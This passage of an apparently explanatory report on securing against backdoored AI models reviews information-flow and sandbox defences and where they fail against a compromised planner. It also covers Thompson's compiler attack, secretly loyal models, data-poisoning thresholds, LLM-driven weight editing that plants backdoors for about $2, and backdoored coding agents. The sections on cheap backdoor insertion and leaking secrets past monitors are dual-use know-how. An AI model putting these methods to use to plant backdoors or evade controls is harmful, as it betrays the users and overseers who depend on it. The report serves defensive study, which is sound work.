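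The result depends on the defender removing a condition completely. A gate that stops most unauthorised deletions makes *A* less likely but does not remove it. The cut sets also apply only to this fleet-wide disaster. Good backups can prevent permanent loss, but they don't undo the first deletion or help with a stolen customer record or a false refund.

Matsuoka compares four kinds of deployment on this basis. With a local chat model that has no tools, *A* and *W* never hold. An isolated agent with tools can wreck its own workspace, and the damage lasts until somebody restores it. When networked agents share memory, broad tools and credentials, all three routes are open. A hardened version of that network blocks each route at two or more points, so the whole fleet should not fail even if one agent does.

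### Tracking where data can go

Information-flow control labels data by origin or secrecy and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. In the support example, the ticket software could label the internal notes "staff only". Anything the model writes after reading them would get the same label, so the reply tool wouldn't send it to the customer. The software doesn't have to recognise the notes in the reply, so translating or encoding them wouldn't help the attacker.

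The drawback is that labels spread, so once the model has read the notes, it cannot send the customer even a harmless reply. Two designs from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, try to reduce this problem. Both target prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in outside text, such as an email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. FIDES labels data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if all the inputs were, and only people allowed to read every input may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

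FIDES then checks two policies before a tool runs. Under the first, the agent can take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to the request. Under the second, it can send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables to stop labels from spreading. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague. The main model, called the planner, receives only a name such as "variable 1" and directs the software to send the variable's contents. The planner's context stays trusted because the emails never enter it. If a task requires reading the emails, a second, quarantined model with no tools processes them. This model can return its answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

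The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals across simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o as the model, attackers succeeded 152 times against a basic agent. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off and never with the checks on. (AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes in that last case, but the researchers looked at them and did not count them as real. In such reviews they excluded actions that the policy allowed and attacks that only altered text.)

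Most of the protection comes from the checks, which also stopped every attack on the basic agent. FIDES lets an agent complete more tasks with those checks on. When there was no attack, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them.

CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes a stricter separation. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model plans the task and a quarantined model processes outside content. The privileged model writes its plan as a program, which an interpreter runs. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the interpreter checks these records against a policy before calling a tool.

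Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL also did well on AgentDojo, but that turning on its policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks. This suggests that better design can recover some of the lost performance.

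### What happens if the planner has the backdoor

Costa and colleagues state that they trust the model itself. The AgentDojo attacks also come through the text that agents read, so the results don't cover a planner with a backdoor in its own weights. It is fairly clear from the two systems' rules that, with such a planner, they would lose much of their protection against harmful actions but keep most of their protection for secrets.

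FIDES labels the planner's output according to its inputs. If the trigger is today's date or a phrase in the user's own request, all the inputs are trusted, so FIDES also labels a malicious payment request "trusted" and the first policy lets it through. CaMeL has the same weakness, because it treats the privileged model's program as the plan that the user wanted.

Ordinary software attaches and combines the secrecy labels, so a backdoored planner can't mark a secret record as public. If the planner tries to email the record to an attacker, the second policy will still block the email. An organisation gets this protection only if it enforces both policies. Costa and colleagues write that under the first policy alone, any release of secret data happens in a trusted context and "can be assumed to be intentional", but that assumption is wrong if the planner is backdoored.

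The remaining leaks are also more serious if the planner has a backdoor. FIDES doesn't track what an observer could learn from the choice or order of the agent's actions. A planner without a backdoor may reveal a little this way by accident, but a backdoored one could deliberately encode information in its actions.

Garby and colleagues found two similar gaps in CaMeL. First, if a program skips the step that would have changed a value's label, the interpreter can leave the value labelled "public" even though it depends on a secret. Second, a blocked attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and the software outside the interpreter allows repeated attempts, which could reveal the rest. The labelling gap would be hard to exploit through a hostile email but easier for a backdoored planner, which writes the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, reports that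 its version inherits this flaw.

These gaps look fixable. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that tracks labels through every step. They proved with the Lean proof checker that secrets cannot influence public results, although an observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes. The proof covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, so the language should protect secrets even from a backdoored planner if the labels are right and all the agent's actions go through it.

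*SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. If one tool's policy doesn't check who receives the data, a backdoored planner can send secrets through that tool.

Both designs make a backdoor harder to trigger. The planner doesn't normally read outside text, so an attacker can't activate its backdoor just by sending an email. In FIDES, however, the planner can see a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. If both models have the same backdoored weights, that answer could serve as the trigger, although one this simple would often go off by accident.

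In the support agent example, FIDES would label the complaints untrusted because customers write them. Under the first policy, a complaint could never lead to a refund, so the agent would be useless for this job. The shop could relax the policy and accept a yes or no from the quarantined model on whether the customer deserves a refund. The backdoored model would then read the trigger phrase and answer yes. The design would still keep the internal notes from the attacker, but the kettle refund would go through as before.

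### Confining agents that write code

Coding agents are harder to confine because they have to run programs and change files. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, presents a system for them called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). ZTAC's threat model fits a backdoored model much better than FIDES's does, because it assumes the attacker controls the model, the software that runs the agent and any code the agent writes.

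The agent runs in a sandbox and can affect files, programs and the network only by sending requests to a separate program, the broker. Before applying the policy, the broker works out which object a request would really affect. For example, if an agent asks to read "config.txt" and that name is a link to the project's password file, ZTAC treats this as a request for the password file and asks a person to approve it. The approval covers that request and that file, can be used once and expires after ten minutes.

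Commey ran 74 scripted attacks and judged each by its actual effect, such as whether a planted secret reached a server. The test also included simpler defences, and ten of the attacks copied incidents that security researchers had disclosed in real coding agents:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Copied incidents that succeeded (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74 | 10 |
| List of permitted tools and commands | 66 | 10 |
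| The same list with a sandbox for commands | 56 | 6 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 0 |

The sandbox in the third row is modelled on those in commercial coding agents, so its poor result is worrying. It confines the commands an agent runs but not the agent itself. It also fails when an agent leaves a file that the developer's own tools later run outside the sandbox.

ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a person to review, so its result depends partly on that person rejecting them. In the two attacks that succeeded, the agent disguised an access key and sent it to a permitted address. The broker scans outgoing traffic for secrets but recognises only known patterns. Commey suggests tracking the data, as FIDES does, or never giving one agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

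These results are encouraging, but Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks. While building the test, he found eight flaws in ZTAC. Seven were the kind of confusion between names and objects that ZTAC is meant to prevent, and he reports that extending the test kept revealing more. The prototype runs on macOS, and the trials used one small project and no real AI agent. Attacks by an independent team on a working agent would provide much stronger evidence.

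Sandlock offers less protection against a hostile agent, because Wang and Zheng trust the software that runs the agent and confine only the code it launches. They evaluated Sandlock's speed and found that it adds about 5 milliseconds when a program starts and doesn't measurably slow down a database.

Some systems watch an agent and intervene after it breaks a rule. Li and colleagues built one called AEGIS for supercomputers. Every second, it compares each agent's file access, network connections and programs with a list of what its task requires, and it can suspend or stop the agent's job. In tests of four types of attack, it caught every attempt, typically after half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had usually left the system. That is a tiny part of a research dataset but enough for a password or card number. AEGIS is therefore useful against bulk theft, but protecting small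 secrets requires a gateway that checks each request before it takes effect.

### The cost of confinement

The main objection to confinement is that it makes agents less useful. In the FIDES tests, average task completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50%. Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary requests. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

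A better model can't recover the whole loss. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow instructions in it, such as an instruction to pay a bill. FIDES blocked these tasks by design because an attacker could have written the file. The bank would have to trust the file, ask a person to approve each payment or do without the feature.

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. The other three needed to start additional programs, set up a separate Python environment or use a convenient form of a common command that ZTAC forbids. Real programming consists mostly of such workflows, so they are the better measure. Delay was a much smaller problem. Most requests took about 4 milliseconds longer, and starting Python took 26 milliseconds instead of 8.

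Approvals also take people's time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when it is needed. A reviewer who sees eight requests an hour may read them all, but one who sees hundreds will probably start approving them out of habit. Commey didn't study reviewers' accuracy or fatigue.

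Bosch and colleagues describe containment as expensive because the infrastructure can require duplicate models, separated data, more complex systems and extra software to link answers to documents. Organisations with less demanding needs tend to rely on cheaper methods, such as measuring results and fixing problems. The study gives no prices, so it is hard to say how large an organisation has to be before containment is worth the money.

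The agencies make dozens of recommendations on how to restrict agents, but still say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This may be the hardest fact for supporters of confinement to explain, because the advice would seem too cautious if strict limits made an untrusted model safe.

Supporters can answer that the advice is provisional. The agencies attribute their caution to immature security practices, evaluation methods and standards, and they recommend giving agents more access in stages. The advice is also consistent with using strict limits, which can reliably stop a model from exceeding its authority but not from misusing it. An organisation should therefore grant only as much authority as it can tolerate being misused. A shop can afford some false £40 refunds. Setting a tolerable loss is much harder for a model that writes software for a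 hospital, because a flaw in its permitted output could itself cause serious harm.

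## The view that limits around a model cannot make up for a compromised one

A model that writes software for a hospital needs permission to change that software, and a backdoor in the model can use the same permission. Some specialists therefore want the model itself to be trustworthy. Banerjee and Aarne make the fullest case for this in *AI Integrity*, which they wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The objection to relying on access control has four steps:

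1. Access control decides who may do what.
2. A backdoored model passes the identity check without any deception. It is the model the hospital chose, it uses the account the hospital gave it, and it has real permission to change the code.
3. The model's harmful output can look like its useful output. A change that lets one user skip a password check may be three lines long, in the same file as a hundred good changes.
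4. The policy decision point can therefore decide correctly, under a sensible policy, and still let the harm through.

The argument holds only to the extent that harmful output looks like useful output, which varies from job to job. In the online shop, the policy could identify the request for another customer's record as improper, but not the refund.

Li and colleagues complain that existing defences check "identity, but not intent". They concede that even their own system, AEGIS, does not count an action as a violation if it is on the agent's list of permitted behaviour. A coding agent's list has to include writing code.

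### A confused deputy and a corrupt one

An older name in computer security for a program that misuses real authority is a "confused deputy." *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into the binary a computer runs, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. When a user asked the compiler to save debugging output under the billing file's name, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

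Nobody had tampered with the compiler. It had both the user's authority and its own, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. The user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and an ordinary user would have no token for the billing file.

Prompt injection works similarly, since the sender of a hostile email uses the authority of the agent that reads it. FIDES and CaMeL take an approach similar to Hardy's by tracking whose data and instructions led to a request.

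A weight backdoor corrupts the deputy itself. The hospital could give its coding model a separate token for every file, and the model would still insert the flaw, using the correct token for the file. Hardy's solution makes sure that a program uses the proper authority for each action, so it doesn't stop a program that does damage with that authority. He mentions this case only in passing, as the "companion problem" of Trojan horses.

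### Thompson's compiler

The classic corrupt deputy is also a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described it in a lecture that Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, dates to October 1983. The C compiler is itself a C program, so programmers use the existing compiler to produce each new version. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, builds his attack in three stages:

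1. A program can print a copy of its own source code, and it can carry any other text along with it.
2. A compiler can retain something that its source no longer contains. Thompson's example is "\v", which stands for a character called the vertical tab. At first, programmers have to write the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source. After compiling that version, they can replace the number with "\v", because the binary already contains the 11 and passes it on to every later version.
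3. Malicious code can persist in the same way. Thompson added code that made the compiler put a secret password into the Unix login program. He added more code that made it reinsert both additions whenever it compiled a new compiler. Then he deleted both from the source.

After that, anyone who compiled the clean source got a compromised compiler, which then produced a compromised login program. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

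*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) reports that Ken Thompson actually built his compromised compiler and used it successfully against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it, and that he later gave assurances that it had not left the company. It also credits Karger and Schell with the first public description of the problem, and proposes a check that uses a second compiler.

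Confining the compiler would not have helped that group. Even if they had let it only read one source file and write one binary, it could still have produced a login program that accepted Thompson's password, because producing the login program was what it was there to do. That program controls access to the computer, which makes it an enforcement point in zero trust terms, and the compiler could have corrupted it without leaving its sandbox.

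Thompson wrote that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) supports this with "strip", a small tool that processes finished programs. A compromised copy preserved the attack through the build of a real Linux distribution. A coding model also produces programs, including login programs and gateways.

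### How far weights resemble a compiler

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, gave Anthropic's Claude Code a 926-word specification for a new coding agent. The resulting agent then implemented the same specification. Monperrus proposes that people review the specification rather than the generated code, but he also notes the parallel with Thompson's compiler attack. A model's weights are as opaque as a compiler's binary, a third party updates them, and a compromise could spread silently into every program the model writes. Reviewers who read only the specification would be in the same position as the Bell Labs programmers who read only clean source code.

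Tampering is harder to detect in a model's weights than in a compiler. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, points out that an analyst can find malicious instructions in a compiler's binary, whereas direct inspection of a model's weights was infeasible when he wrote. He adds that people may dismiss a planted vulnerability as a hallucination or poor code. A compiler is supposed to translate exactly, so one unexplained instruction is good evidence of tampering, but coding models make mistakes so often that a planted flaw can look like an ordinary one.

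The comparison is weaker on self-reproduction. Thompson's compiler reinserted its malicious code whenever it compiled a new version of itself, but a model doesn't compile its successor. The nearest equivalent is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that earlier backdoors mostly did not pass to the student. They then designed a backdoor that could pass, using a trigger made of several words that are each common in training text.

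Even unrelated data can carry a backdoor, at least in part. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student model on number sequences that the teacher generated, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. But *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a different backdoor, which made the teacher refuse requests, did not transfer through a similar channel. Such transfer also seems to require that the teacher and student start from the same base model.

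Agents that rewrite their own software come closer to Thompson's case. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an attack that poisons benchmarks, the tests such agents use to improve themselves. A contaminated agent later wrote vulnerable code in neutral tasks. Unlike Thompson's attack, this one depended on things the attacker did not control, such as how the agent improves itself and which model it uses.

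Thompson's compiler therefore supports the argument about permitted output well, but it is much weaker support for the fear that every later model will inherit a backdoor. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee thinks this could change once AI systems can train their own successors, because a compromised model could then deliberately pass on its hidden aims.

### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

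Banerjee and Aarne start with sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. Performance tests usually reveal it. They worry more about subversion, in which the model works for the attacker, and describe three kinds.

A model with a systematic bias might slant everything it writes towards one government's views. Testers can find this bias by asking many questions on sensitive topics, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A basic, triggered backdoor might stop a military drone from engaging targets that carry a certain visual marker.

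The most serious kind of compromise is a sophisticated secret loyalty. A model with one would pursue a particular actor's interests across many situations, choosing its own methods and acting without a specific trigger. Banerjee and Aarne write that current models lack the capabilities for this but may soon have them.

Researchers have already built a limited version. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, compared with at most 2.5% where the user's views did not meet it and 1% where the views favoured somebody else. The researchers fixed both the condition and the response in advance, so this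 is still closer to a backdoor than to a model that makes its own plans. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether anyone can build the broader kind with current methods.

*AI Integrity* opens with a hypothetical scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal the logins of engineers at an AI company, work out which data its filters let through, and fill public code repositories with it. The company trains its next coding model on this data. The model then writes subtle vulnerabilities when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles that federal contractors use, but rarely enough to stay within the normal error rate for AI-written code. Banks, defence contractors and agencies install the code. The company's researchers discover the backdoor nine months later,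 and by then nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code.

Segmentation would give the victims some protection. But if the same model wrote a bank's gateways, the barriers between the bank's segments may have flaws too.

Banerjee, one of the authors, doubts the scenario. He wrote in an earlier post that a trigger as broad as "American code" would quite plausibly have gone off during the developer's own tests. An obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but it would affect only code that contains it. He is more concerned about attackers who plant such a phrase in systems they have already penetrated, which would be a serious attack on chosen targets but not on a whole economy.

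### What Banerjee and Aarne want to secure

Their proposals begin with the developer's infrastructure. They want several people to authorise each deployment and each change to the training data, which would be kept in storage that nobody can alter unnoticed. They would also keep the filtering methods secret and divide them among teams, so that no insider knows the whole system. Developers could plant known malicious samples to check that the filters still work. Ideally, a developer would also record the model's provenance by saving the weights, data batches and random seeds at every training step, but they expect this to require an impractical amount of storage.

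The tools used to build a model also need protection. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* describes research in which a compiler inserted a backdoor into a machine-learning model while compiling it.

For the training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend filters and methods that trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. They calculate that filters alone are not enough. If 250 poisoned documents can backdoor a model and a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, that would be about 0.0003% of the training text. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough at this size, but the experiment behind that figure only tested models up to 13 billion parameters.

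The authors also want developers to examine each saved version of the model, both by testing its behaviour and by analysing its weights.

Almost all of this is work for the developer. A hospital that downloads a model can't change how another company trains its models. Banerjee and Aarne also limit their proposals to the most advanced models, which leaves out many of the models people download. They hope voluntary NIST standards would give buyers some assurance. The standards would have three levels, from defence against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million to defence against states that can assign 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion. Banerjee and Aarne say defences against state attackers need more research before they can be used.

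They do not reject confinement either. Monitoring, restricted autonomy and sandboxing make up the last of their four layers of defence. They describe this layer as an extension of zero trust and call it the least developed of the four. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* is somewhat more positive, arguing that robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, provided the attacker has not compromised the monitor as well.

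The dispute is over how much protection limits can provide against a compromised model, which probably depends on the model's job. Limits can prevent most of the harm a refund agent might do, because a policy can state nearly everything that matters about a refund. No access policy can specify what secure code looks like, so limits can do much less to protect against a coding agent.

### The questions of fact that divide the three views

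- **How easy is it to plant a backdoor?** If an outsider can do it with a few web pages, a signature from an honest developer offers little comfort. If it takes an insider, signing and better security at the developer would prevent much more.
- **Does it happen outside research?** A company deciding how much to spend on defences needs some idea of how common attacks are.
- **Can testers find or remove a backdoor before use?** Reliable detection would strengthen the case for verification and make strict confinement less necessary.
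- **How much harm can pass through permitted output?** The greater the harm, the weaker the case for relying on confinement.
- **Can other models check a suspect one?** Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers for this purpose. If the checks work, an organisation could use a model without having to trust it, but models that learned from the same poisoned data might miss the same flaw.

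## How easily can a backdoor be put into weights or training data?

Anyone who can alter a finished model can now put a backdoor into it cheaply. In one set of recent experiments, doing so took a request to another language model and about $2. It is less clear what an outsider can do by publishing text for a developer to collect as training data. A few hundred documents can be enough to create a backdoor, but researchers have shown this only for simple behaviour in fairly small models.

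### Training data that changes after release

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether an outsider could do that. Many large image datasets are just lists of web addresses with captions. Storing the images would be expensive and sharing them could infringe copyright, so each user downloads them from the original websites, perhaps years after the dataset's publisher looked at them. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever registers them next can serve different images.

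The researchers found this weakness in ten popular datasets. In 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, roughly 40,000 images, for $60 a year. The researchers registered some of the lapsed domain names, served no images from them, and in six months logged more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

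Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They succeeded 60% of the time when they tried to make the model mislabel a chosen picture, and more than 90% of the time when they tried to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as indecent. An attacker could have bought the necessary domain names for $1,000. These attacks caused errors on particular pictures and did not create a backdoor with a reusable trigger. They did show that an outsider could get harmful data into a training set and that a tiny amount could change a model's behavior.

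Text from Wikipedia had a similar weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and an outsider could predict quite precisely when a snapshot would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot permanently.

The remedy for the image datasets is to publish a hash of every image, so that users can discard any that have changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. The check also discards images with harmless changes, such as resizing by a website, which are very common. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images no longer closely matched the originals. A developer who requires exact matches would lose at least that many, which may be why some later datasets were released without hashes.

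### About 250 documents

Researchers used to think of poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, and in one experiment they assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned documents as models grew, and the attack would eventually become impractical.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned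 documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

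The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For a model with *N* parameters and 20 tokens of training text per parameter, their share of the data is:

$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20N} = \frac{21{,}000}{N}
$$

The poisoned text makes up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.1% of the larger model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

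The result is probably not specific to gibberish. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

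They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

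Banerjee and Aarne's calculation for a model with 5 trillion parameters rests on this experiment, although such a model would be nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. Across the 20-fold range of sizes they tested, a given number of poisoned documents had about the same effect, so there is no particular reason to expect a sudden change at 14 billion parameters, but 5 trillion is a large extrapolation. Souly and colleagues also used 20 tokens of training text per parameter, while developers often use far more.

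The experiment also skipped two obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so no filter could remove them. And they measured the pretraining backdoors without giving the models realistic safety training afterwards, so they write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

The behaviour the backdoor triggers may matter even more. Producing gibberish is easy to learn and to notice. To write slightly insecure code for one government's contractors, a model would have to recognise a much vaguer condition and do something much more skilful. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

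### Language models that edit other models

An attacker who has the finished model can write a backdoor directly into its weights, without getting anything past a developer's filters. Researchers have been able to do this for several years, but they had to work out which weights to change and how. In November 2026, several teams reported using a language model to do that work. They built on a demonstration that GPT-6 Astra could improve a small model's performance in mathematics by editing its weights, without any training.

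In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model set to a low level of reasoning, edit the weights of three open models to insert a backdoor. The target models had between 0.8 and 3 billion parameters and judged whether film or business reviews were positive. DeepSeek's instructions were to make a target call positive reviews negative whenever a certain symbol appeared in a certain place. It had several hundred labelled reviews and could test its edits on the target, but it had no training tools and no hints about where to make changes.

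All 18 attempts succeeded, and the smallest edit changed 6,144 of 1.24 billion numbers. The attack success rate averaged 99.2% on the kind of reviews the editor had worked with and 97.6% on the other kind. An attempt took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees on average, or about $31 for the whole series. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose by 0.3 percentage points. Average scores on seven multiple-choice tests barely changed. The largest average loss on any benchmark was 1.7 points, on a strictly marked mathematics test, although one edited model lost about 6 points in mathematics.

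Liu and colleagues also checked whether inputs similar to the trigger, such as the symbol appearing twice, activated the backdoor by mistake. In the editor's first versions they often did, and errors on these inputs rose by 25 to 55 percentage points. After several rounds of testing and revision, the average worst-case rise was under 4 points.

That ability to test edits may explain why another team had much less success with DeepSeek's model. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to backdoor other models by editing their weights, without running them or seeing any examples of their tasks. All five put a working backdoor into a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, and four did so in a larger image classifier. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded in backdooring a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that sorted news articles by topic. Its backdoor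 worked on all 1,710 triggered articles and lowered accuracy on ordinary articles from 94.8% to 94.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's backdoor worked on only 3.5% of triggered articles and lowered ordinary accuracy to 75.5%.

The tasks and targets differed, so the results are not directly comparable. But a weaker editor that can try again seems able to do what only the strongest could do blind, and anyone who has downloaded a model can run it as often as they like. Wang and colleagues report single outcomes from each editor, so their results do not show how often a new request to GPT-6 Astra would succeed.

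These backdoors changed a one-word answer. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to produce an effect an attacker might want. They asked agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to edit five open models that process both images and text and have about 0.9 to 4.3 billion parameters. Three screen images for unsafe content, and the other two read text in pictures. The trigger was a pattern too faint for people to see.

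On three sets of test images, the altered screening models passed 93% to 100% of triggered images that they would otherwise have flagged. The altered reading models gave the attacker's chosen answer, "1337", for 78% to 100% of triggered documents. The 78% figure came from one model on scanned receipts, many of them tall and narrow. When the attack failed on these receipts, the model produced a garbled version of the attacker's answer, never the right one. On images without the trigger, scores changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

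Each successful run cost $10 to $29, and most took about two hours. The instructions presented the job as harmless weight editing, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the eight runs. Better filters might stop more, but an attacker could switch to an open-weight editor such as DeepSeek's.

When Dabholkar and colleagues quantized the edited models, most either stopped working properly or gave noticeably different answers to ordinary inputs, while the original models remained usable. A user who compresses an edited model to fit a smaller machine might therefore notice that something is wrong. But a careful attacker could check for this before publishing, and one of the screening models kept both its backdoor and its normal behaviour at both compression levels the team tried.

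### A larger model and a coding agent

The altered models described so far have been small, but some of the researchers behind the chat-template attack have also put a backdoor into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used conventional training and changed only 0.019% of the model's weights, all in a memory component that looks up stored values for short sequences of tokens and feeds them into the rest of the model. A few recent models have such a component because it adds knowledge without much extra computation.

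The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger, a meaningless string, was present. On two standard sets of such requests, one of 115 and one of 50, the model complied with 47.8% and 64.0% when the trigger was present, and 0.9% and 0% when it was absent. A different trigger raised compliance on the first set to 67.0%. The altered model answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could be due to chance.

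Fogel and colleagues had reached 96.6% in a specially built model with 14.2 million parameters that chose one of five tools. The lower rates in the large model may reflect the harder behaviour, the model's size or the team's limit on which weights it could change. Even 48% would be enough for an attacker who can try more than once. The team presents the result as proof that the attack is possible and does not estimate how common it is.

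*Kerkoporta* studies backdoors in coding agents with permission to run commands, the case that most worries critics of confinement. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. When an agent came across the trigger in a file or filename, it would run a command of the attacker's choosing while doing ordinary work. Depending on the version, the command deleted the user's working files, leaked everything the user typed at the command line, or gave the attacker remote access.

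On tasks like those in the training data, the attack succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. A harder test used five real software projects that the models had not seen in training. With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the success rate on this test ranged from 33% to 63%. With one for every two, it ranged from 84% to 95%, and further training raised one model's success rate to 96.2%. The corpus contained about 2,400 solved tasks, so these ratios imply roughly 600 and 1,200 poisoned examples. An attacker who could insert only a few would probably fail with this method.

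The backdoor initially made the agents perform worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the smaller model fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger from 54.3% to 47.4%. Brief further training on clean tasks brought the smaller model back to 40.9%, and it beat the original on a second benchmark. The larger model did not recover, scoring 47.3%, mostly because it ran out of time on more tasks. The team writes that a backdoored model can outperform the clean one and so attract users. The smaller model did outperform its clean version on one benchmark, but a buyer would have seen lower scores from the larger one.

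Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. Their backdoored agents wrote about the trigger in their reasoning before acting on it, which gave anyone reading that reasoning a chance to notice. When the researchers removed the remarks about the trigger from the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less.

On the other hand, the team could restrict a backdoor to one harness. When a particular tool was available in Claude Code, one version worked in 63% of trials for the smaller model and 95% for the larger. Without the tool, or in a different harness, it never worked. An organisation that tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could miss such a backdoor even if its tests included the trigger phrase.

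### The access each route needs

| Study | What the attacker changes | Largest model tested | Success | Cost or equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
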